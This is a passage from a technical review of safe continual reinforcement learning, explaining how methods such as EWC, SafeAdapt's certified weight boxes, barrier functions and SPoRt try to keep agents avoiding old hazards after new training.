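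Safe EWC had no such spikes, but its total cost on the button task was much higher than CPO's, so it evidently tilted the mug at other times. A steady cost curve shows that the change of task had little immediate effect, though the agent may have been unsafe all along.

### A penalty with no gradient

Coursey and colleagues also tried adding 5 times the cost to the network's loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. On the cheetah, this version had a reward of 2,036.6, forgetting of 0.242 and a cost of 6,422.6. They suggest the cost term was too weak compared with the rest of the loss.

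However, these figures are identical to those for PPO with EWC, down to the standard deviations of 555.9 for reward and 3,476.4 for cost. A weak penalty would have changed at least some of the digits after millions of training steps. A more likely explanation, though the paper does not give it, is that the penalty had no effect at all. Training changes the weights according to the gradient of the loss, meaning how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. The recorded cost C is a number that the simulator has already returned, so it doesn't respond to the weights, and

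$$\nabla_\theta\left[L(\theta) + 5C\right] = \nabla_\theta L(\theta).$$

With the same random seeds, the two versions would then train identically. A mistake in copying the table could also have produced identical rows. Either way, the experiment does not show that a penalty in the loss works worse than one in the reward.

Lagrangian PPO shows that a cost term in the loss can work. The term multiplies each action's cost advantage by a ratio that depends on the action's current probability. The weights determine that probability, so the term has a gradient and training makes costly actions less likely. On the cheetah, Lagrangian PPO kept the cost to 831, compared with 7,368 for plain PPO.

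### How far this applies to hazard regions

Of the three benchmarks, only the arm has a hazard with a location, the mug. The speed limits apply everywhere. The mug is easy to find because the agent observes its position and knocking it over leaves a full record. No new kind of hazard appears in any of the benchmarks.

The agents are also told when each task ends. EWC needs this information because it saves the weights and calculates their importance at that point. In the running example, a change detector would have to supply it. If the detector responded late, EWC would save weights that training on the new conditions had already altered. Coursey and colleagues list imperfect detection of task changes as an open problem.

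A more basic difficulty is that EWC can protect a habit that has become fatal. During the first task, the agent learns to move right from (1,4) to (2,4), and EWC gives high importance to the weights behind that move. When (2,4) later becomes deadly, the penalty resists the change the agent needs to make. Cost-Fisher EWC doesn't help, because the crossings were safe when they were recorded and so count fully towards the importances. If the designer had kept the recorded moves, the agent could drop the crossings of (2,4) after the first accident and recalculate the importances without them. This would weaken the pull towards the old move, but the penalty could still hold the weights in place if other moves depend on them.

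EWC therefore works better when old conditions return, such as when a robot loses a leg and then has it repaired, than when a lasting change requires the agent to unlearn part of its old behaviour. A separate hazard map avoids this conflict.

Coursey and colleagues recommend that future methods explicitly retain safety constraints, for example by using EWC to protect the weights that matter for safety and replay buffers to rehearse safety-critical states. On the grid, that would mean including the cells around both hazards in every importance calculation, whether or not the agent's latest route passes them.

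### Limits on the policy's parameters

An older method does retain the constraints of earlier tasks explicitly. Bou Ammar, Tutunov and Eaton (2015), in *Safe Policy Search for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Sublinear Regret*, describe each task's policy by a list of numbers, α_t, and build all these lists from shared components:

$$\alpha_t = L s_t, \qquad A_t\,\alpha_t \le b_t.$$

The matrix L holds knowledge that all tasks share, and s_t describes how task t uses it. The inequality defines which parameters are safe for that task.

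Suppose two robots need the policy parameters (2,1) and (4,2). Both policies are multiples of one shared component, (2,1), with s = 1 for the first robot and s = 2 for the second. If the second robot is safe only when its first parameter is at most 3, the method has to change that robot's policy, for instance by reducing s to 1.5, which gives (3,1.5).

In each round, the agent first looks for the parameters that work best on everything it has seen, ignoring safety. It then moves them into the allowed region, where the constraints of every earlier task still hold, so it can't change its shared knowledge to suit a new task if that would make an old policy unsafe.

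Bou Ammar and colleagues prove that regret over R rounds grows no faster than √R, so quadrupling the number of rounds doubles the bound on total regret and halves the bound on average regret per round. The proof uses simplified, linear versions of the losses and measures regret against the best fixed solution that satisfies the constraints.

They tested the method on ten versions each of a mass on a spring, a cart with a pole and a simulated four-rotor drone. The drone's policy entered the safe region after one observation of the task, compared with 545 for ordinary policy gradient learning and 510 for an earlier lifelong method. This is expected, because only the new method moves the parameters into the safe region at every round. Coursey and colleagues note that the study did not measure forgetting.

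Writing the inequality is difficult for a hazard region because someone has to know which parameters are safe. In the tests, this information was given in advance. Bou Ammar and colleagues mention forbidden positions as a possible constraint, but avoiding the cell at (3,3) is hard to express as a few linear limits on a neural network's weights. The agent would also need a new inequality for each new hazard it discovered.

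### Barriers around known limits

Control engineers often prevent violations with a *barrier function*, which grows without limit as a system approaches a boundary. For example, −ln(x), where x is the distance to the boundary, is 0 at a distance of 1, 2.3 at 0.1 and 4.6 at 0.01. A controller that keeps the function finite never reaches the boundary.

*Online Continual Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Optimal Control of Mobile Robot Formations* (Ganie and Jagannathan, 2024) combines a barrier with a penalty much like EWC's to control robots that follow a leader while staying within set limits. The method estimates each weight's importance from the error in the network's value predictions and protects each layer separately. It improved performance by 35% in simulation, but Coursey and colleagues point out that the tests covered few environments and used no standard measures of safety or continual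 learning.

Related studies combine constraints with continual learning. Ganie and Jagannathan (2026) report an 80% improvement in performance over recent methods on a two-joint robot arm (*Safety Aware Continual Reinforcement Learning-Based Output Tracking Control of Nonlinear Continuous-Time Systems*). Soleimani and Jagannathan used barriers to keep drones within predefined limits while learning several tasks (*Enhanced Continual Reinforcement Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Heterogeneous Quadrotors Formation*). Ganie and Jagannathan (2024) report a 25% lower cost over several tasks for a formation of mobile robots (*Optimal Trajectory Tracking of Uncertain Nonlinear Continuous-Time Strict-Feedback Systems with Dynamic Constraints*).

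A barrier is a good way to enforce a limit that the designer already knows. In these methods the network learns to control the machine, and the barrier keeps the boundary outside the network, where later training can't erase it. But someone has to know that cell (2,4) is dangerous before they can put a barrier around it.

### Newer methods

Robots that train in simulation and then keep learning in the real world face a similar problem. According to *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), the method in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) first trains a policy under varied simulated conditions, then combines safe reinforcement learning with a penalty on changing the policy's important parameters. *Who Improves the Robot?* also recommends that a robot stop exploring if none of the available trials is safe enough.

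Other recent methods recalculate the constraint instead of trying to preserve it in the policy. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* describes a driving system that does this in three steps:

1. From a few moves at the start of an episode, a network estimates the current conditions, such as how dense and aggressive the traffic is.
2. A second network predicts how these conditions will develop over at least ten episodes.
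3. A third network makes a deliberately low estimate of the car's future clearance, and a filter rejects any sequence of actions that could make it too small.

The clearance is the distance to the nearest vehicle minus a safe distance that grows with speed. If the safe distance is 5 metres plus one second of travel, a car moving at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres, so a vehicle 30 metres away leaves a clearance of 5 metres. The system substantially reduced collisions, including when changes were stronger or weaker than those in training. It generally still worked on road layouts it had not trained on.

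The method assumes that conditions change in a pattern the agent can learn. This may be true of rush-hour traffic, but it is not true of a single cell that turns deadly without warning. The forecasting network also has to keep learning. It trains on replayed sequences of past episodes so that it can adjust quickly when the pattern changes.

In Tomashevskiy's similar system, removing any of the three kinds of adaptive constraint increased violations, so each seems to help reduce them. But the system read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, while a real car would have to estimate them. The tests also measured only violations, reward and clearance, not whether the underlying policy could still drive safely in earlier conditions.

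Without such a layer, a policy's safety depends on its weights. EWC penalises harmful changes to them but doesn't rule them out, and Anisimov and colleagues found that agents trained with it can still forget safe behaviour from an earlier task.

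## Proving that an update cannot undo old avoidance

Anisimov and colleagues replace EWC's penalty with fixed limits on the weights. Their method, SafeAdapt, finds a range for every weight in the policy's network such that any policy within all the ranges still avoids the old hazards. It has three phases:

1. List every safety-critical state of the old task and the actions that are safe there.
2. Starting from a policy that is safe in all those states, find ranges of weights, as wide as possible, within which every policy is provably safe.
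3. Train on the new task with an ordinary algorithm such as PPO. After each step, move any weight that has left its range back to the nearest end.

With two weights, the ranges form a rectangle around the starting policy. With thousands, they form a box in as many dimensions.

An action is unsafe if it has any chance of leading into a hazard at the next step. When (3,3) is the only hazard on the five-by-five grid, the list has four cells, each with three safe actions. The designer can write the list from a rule such as "beside a hole, moving towards it is unsafe", without a full model of the environment.

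The starting policy must be safe in every listed state, including those off its usual route. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, so Anisimov and colleagues gave their policies extra training on those states. If the policy still fails the test, the algorithm stops, because any box around an unsafe policy includes that policy.

### Bounding what a network can do

A box contains infinitely many policies, so nobody can test them one at a time. *Interval bound propagation* instead calculates the lowest and highest values that each part of the network could produce.

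Suppose a neuron receives the inputs 1 and 2. Its first weight can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and its second from −0.3 to −0.1. The lowest possible output is 0.4 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.2, and the highest is 0.6 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.4. If the neuron then replaces negative values with zero, its output lies between 0 and 0.4. The next layer takes this range as its input, and the calculation continues up to the scores the network gives each action.

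*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) used interval bound propagation to train image classifiers that withstand small changes to their inputs. In SafeAdapt, the input is a known state and the weights vary. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) had already found such boxes of weights for image and text classifiers. It reports that one calculation takes no more computation than four ordinary passes through the network.

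The bounds are always valid but often too wide. Suppose the neuron's output h lies between 0 and 0.4, and the network gives a safe action the score h + 0.1 and an unsafe action the score h. The safe action always scores 0.1 higher. But the method calculates the two ranges separately, getting 0.1 to 0.5 for the safe action and 0 to 0.4 for the unsafe one. Because these ranges overlap, it cannot prove that the safe action scores higher. The excess width builds up from layer to layer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that in deep networks this can force the ranges in the early layers to become so narrow that those layers can hardly learn.

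### Why the threshold is M/(1+M)

SafeAdapt has to prove that the most likely action is safe. "Most likely" switches abruptly from one action to another, which gives an optimiser no gradient to follow, so the method works with the total probability of all safe actions instead. If a state has M safe actions, the policy passes when

$$\sum_{a\ \text{safe}} \pi(a|s) > \frac{M}{1+M}.$$

The safe actions then have an average probability above 1/(1+M), so at least one of them exceeds that value. The unsafe actions have a combined probability below 1 − M/(1+M) = 1/(1+M), so each unsafe action is below that value. The most likely action must therefore be safe.

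With two safe actions, the threshold is 2/3. If each has a probability of 0.34, their total is 0.68, which is above the threshold. Even if a single unsafe action has all of the remaining 0.32, that action is still less likely than either safe one.

A total below the threshold doesn't show that the policy is unsafe. Anisimov and colleagues give an example with two safe actions and one unsafe action. Probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 for the safe actions leave 0.40 for the unsafe one, so the policy is safe with a total of 0.60. Probabilities of 0.38 and 0.23 leave 0.39, so the policy is unsafe, although its total is higher. (In one line of their formal proposition, they write that any total at or below the threshold means the policy is unsafe, but their own examples disprove this.)

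To cover a whole box, the method assumes the worst case, giving every safe action its lowest possible score and every unsafe action its highest. Suppose that at (2,3), "up" scores at least 3, "down" and "left" at least 0, and the fatal move "right" at most 2. The network assigns probabilities in proportion to e^score, so the safe actions get a total probability of 0.749. This is just below the threshold of 0.75 for three safe actions, so the box fails even though "up" always scores higher than "right".

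Dividing all the scores by a number below 1, called the *temperature*, increases the differences between them without changing which action is most likely. With a temperature of 0.5, the total rises to 0.88 and the box passes. The proof works at any temperature.

### Choosing the box

If α_i is how far weight i may move in either direction, SafeAdapt looks for the largest box by solving

$$\max_{\alpha \ge 0}\; \sum_i \log \alpha_i \quad\text{subject to every policy in the box passing the threshold.}$$

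Maximising the sum of the logarithms maximises the volume of the box. The optimiser can narrow one range to widen another, since ranges of width 0.1 and 0.4 give the same volume as two of width 0.2.

The largest box isn't necessarily the most useful. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that their optimiser allowed wide ranges for weights that hardly affected the output, while almost freezing those that the next task needed. The boxes that allowed the best learning appeared early in the search, so the researchers saved boxes throughout the search.

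Knowing something about the next task helped much more. On a handwritten-digit test, a network whose weights were confined to a plain box reached an accuracy of 0.20 on the second task. Using a few samples from that task to decide which weights to leave free raised the accuracy to 0.73, compared with 0.39 for the best result without such samples. An agent facing an unannounced hazard would not have these samples in advance.

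In the last phase, if a weight starts at 0.50 with a half-width of 0.10 and PPO moves it to 0.67, SafeAdapt sets it to 0.60.

### Results on small grids

Anisimov and colleagues compared SafeAdapt with ordinary PPO and with EWC over ten training runs. They moved the holes in Frozen Lake or the apples in Poisoned Apple between the two tasks. The table shows averages after adaptation.

| Test | Method | Old task: critical-state safety | Old task: trajectory safety | Old task: reward | New task: reward |
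|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4×4 | PPO | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, 5×5 | PPO | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| | EWC | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Frozen Lake, 8×8 | PPO | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | EWC | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

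On the small Frozen Lake, EWC kept the agent safe in 94% of the critical states, but the agent still ended up in a hole in four of ten runs. SafeAdapt prevented this without slowing the agent's progress on the new task. Its perfect safety scores are also stronger evidence than ten successful runs would normally be, because each run had its own proof.

SafeAdapt preserves safety but not necessarily skill. On Poisoned Apple, its reward on the old task fell from 1.96 before adaptation to 0.91, the same as for unprotected PPO. The agent still avoided the poisoned apples but collected fewer good ones.

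The restriction began to hurt performance on the largest grid, where SafeAdapt did not always solve the new task. Its average score there was 0.88. Each run scores either 0 or 1, so this average fits seven successes in eight runs but is impossible with ten, and the figures for this grid probably leave out two runs. On a six-by-six grid, SafeAdapt solved the new task every time but reached the old goal in only eight of ten runs.

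Both environments also show the agent which layout it is in. Frozen Lake supplies a task label, and Poisoned Apple shows the apples' positions. The agent can therefore avoid a cell in the old layout and cross it in the new one. In the running example, however, the agent sees only its own cell, so what it learns about (2,4) has to fit the same inputs as what it knows about (3,3).

### What the theorem covers

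The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that every safety-critical state has at least one safe action, that the starting policy passes the threshold, and that the agent always takes its most likely action. Under these conditions, the agent chooses a safe action in every safety-critical state of the old task after every training step. This holds wherever the agent starts and whatever the new task's rewards are.

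The guarantee covers only the actions listed as unsafe. When (2,4) turns deadly, moving right from (1,4) is not on the list, so a policy inside the box can make that move. The agent still has to learn about the new hazard from an accident, a mentor or a sensor.

A correct list can also become outdated. *Physical AI* notes that safety claims apply to particular policies, robot bodies and operating conditions, and hold only under their original assumptions. After the wheel wears, for example, the list is missing "up" at (3,1). The proof about the network's choices is still correct, but some of those choices are now unsafe.

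Some environments do not meet the condition that every safety-critical state has a safe action. Earlier examples are the slippery grid, where every move beside a hazard carries some risk, and the up-or-right grid, where (2,3) has no safe action. Anisimov and colleagues suggest taking the list from a shield that looks several steps ahead, which would keep the agent out of (2,3).

The requirement that the agent take its most likely action matters if old conditions return during training, because PPO samples its actions. With three safe actions and a temperature of 1 in the proof, a certified policy could still choose a fatal action almost 25% of the time. Over ten visits to that state, the chance of avoiding a fatal action every time could be as low as about 6%. A lower temperature in the proof could allow an even higher probability of a fatal action.

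The theorem also does not show that the box contains a policy that performs well on either task. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment* (Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli) addresses this problem for the old task by restricting training to weights that provably preserve the agent's behaviour on it. In Frozen Lake and a simulated lunar lander, this was the only method tested that preserved the behaviour both provably and in practice, and the agents could still learn. As with EWC, however, the preserved behaviour could include a habit that has become fatal, such as walking through (2,4).

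### When new holes keep appearing

Anisimov and colleagues tested only one change of task and left longer sequences to future work. Their method still suggests what would happen if hazards kept appearing, though this reasoning goes beyond their paper.

Suppose the box for (3,3) lets one weight vary between 0.40 and 0.60. When (2,4) becomes deadly, the agent still walks into it under its current policy, so no box around that policy can be safe for both hazards. The agent must first learn to avoid (2,4) without leaving the old box. If this moves the weight to 0.57, the designer can certify a new box around the new policy. To keep the old guarantee, the new box must lie inside the old one. SafeAdapt's ranges extend equally far on either side of the current weight, so the new range can be at most 0.54 to 0.60, less than a third as wide as before.

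When a weight goes outside its range, SafeAdapt moves it back to the exact end of that range. If the weight ends up at 0.60, a symmetric range around it has no width, so the weight can never change again. Separate upper and lower limits, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use, would avoid this particular problem.

Each new hazard can narrow the ranges within which the proof allows the weights to change. If each hazard leaves 70% of every range, less than 3% of the original range remains after ten hazards. At some point the box formed by these ranges may contain no policy that avoids the latest hazard, even if the same network could avoid all of them with weights outside the box. The designer would then have to give up the old proof or rely on something else, such as a shield, for the new hazard.

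Experiments with image classifiers suggest that this need not happen quickly. In *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022) placed each task's box inside the previous one and measured the total width of its ranges. This total shrank faster under stronger guarantees, but even the strictest setting they tested left some room. In a separate test, the network could still learn new tasks at the end of a sequence of 20.

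Wołczyk and colleagues guaranteed less than a fatal hazard requires. In one example, the network classified 95.3% of images correctly after the first task, and the method guaranteed that it would keep 95% of that accuracy, or about 90.5%. An agent that is allowed to fail in one safety-critical state out of ten may die there. They also warn that very long sequences of tasks or very deep networks could shrink the box of allowed weights to nothing.

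Constraining a network's internal activations instead of its weights still leaves less free space for later tasks. *InTAct* (2025) protects ranges of these activations, and the protected region grows as tasks accumulate, so the method adds penalties that keep the region compact.

Keeping the old hazard lists may be a better solution. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues show that if data from earlier tasks are still available, a designer can certify one box for all the tasks together instead of using only the overlap between old boxes. Hazard lists are small; on the grid, eight moves cover both (3,3) and (2,4).

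After each update, the designer could then calculate a new box around the current policy for the complete list. This box need not lie inside the old one, so the agent could move much further than any single box allows while staying inside a certified box at every step. If a hazard disappeared, the designer could delete its entries, and the next box might be wider, whereas nested boxes can never widen. Each additional hazard still rules out some policies, but the agent no longer loses room merely because of the order in which it learned about the hazards. Nobody appears to have tested this for reinforcement learning.

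### Limiting how far the policy's choices can change

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, limit changes in the policy's action probabilities instead of its weights. They start with a policy that is usually safe, run it many times and calculate an upper limit ε on its chance of failing in an episode. The new policy may then make any action at most α times as likely as before, in any state. Over an episode of T steps, this gives

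$$P(\text{failure}) \le \varepsilon\,\alpha^T.$$

Each step multiplies the probability of a fatal sequence of actions by at most α, so T steps multiply it by at most α^T. On the five-by-five grid, with α = 1.1 and eight moves, this probability can roughly double.

Calculating ε requires only the number of failed attempts, which an agent's operator would still have after the agent enters a black hole. The designer doesn't need to list the hazards or know how the environment works. If the operator measures ε on an old task, the same formula also gives an upper limit on how much of that task's safety the agent can forget.

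However, the bound grows very quickly as α increases. In a navigation test with episodes of up to 21 steps, the starting policy's failure probability had an upper limit of 0.9%. Allowing α = 1.12 raised the guaranteed limit to about 10% and let the agent reach its goal about 2% sooner. At α = 1.25, the guaranteed limit was useless because it reached 100%. Observed failures were much rarer. When Cloete and colleagues trained the agent with the limit in place, 1,000 test episodes gave an upper confidence limit of about 2.5% even at α = 100.

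The formula assumes the environment stays the same. A more general version allows the dynamics to change if the combined probability of choosing an action and reaching a given next state rises by no more than a factor of α. If entering (2,4) could not destroy the agent before the change but can afterwards, no finite α is large enough.

Some guarantees about "safe" updates don't concern hazards. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2026) proves that keeping each new policy close to the current one ensures steady improvement. "Safe" here means that performance doesn't get worse, so an agent could get more reward on average while forgetting a hazard that it rarely approaches. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) proves that training cannot move a language model's weights out of a fixed region, so the model can learn without any change to its released file. This doesn't guarantee that the model keeps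 any particular behaviour.

### Leaving the weights free

Another way to preserve old avoidance is to put the safety guarantee outside the part of the network that keeps learning. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) first trains a backup policy that can bring a robot back to a set of states already proved safe. The main policy then learns through a final layer that adjusts its actions so that the backup policy can always take over. This layer works much like a run-time shield and needs a model of how the robot moves to predict where the backup policy would lead. The paper tests the method on robots whose state has up to ten dimensions, whereas SafeAdapt requires finite grids.

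Designers can also repair a proof after conditions change. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) does this with a *barrier certificate*, a function that proves a system cannot pass from its safe states into unsafe ones. The function is a neural network, and the method first tries to repair the proof by adjusting only that network's last layer while keeping the policy fixed. If this fails, it adjusts the policy as well, and as a last resort it retrains both for the affected region.

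This approach suits a lasting change better than a fixed box, because the policy can give up behaviour that has become dangerous. On the five-by-five grid, adjusting the proof alone could not make the route through (2,4) safe, so the repair would have to change the policy too. The agent would have no guarantee about the new hazard until the repair succeeded.
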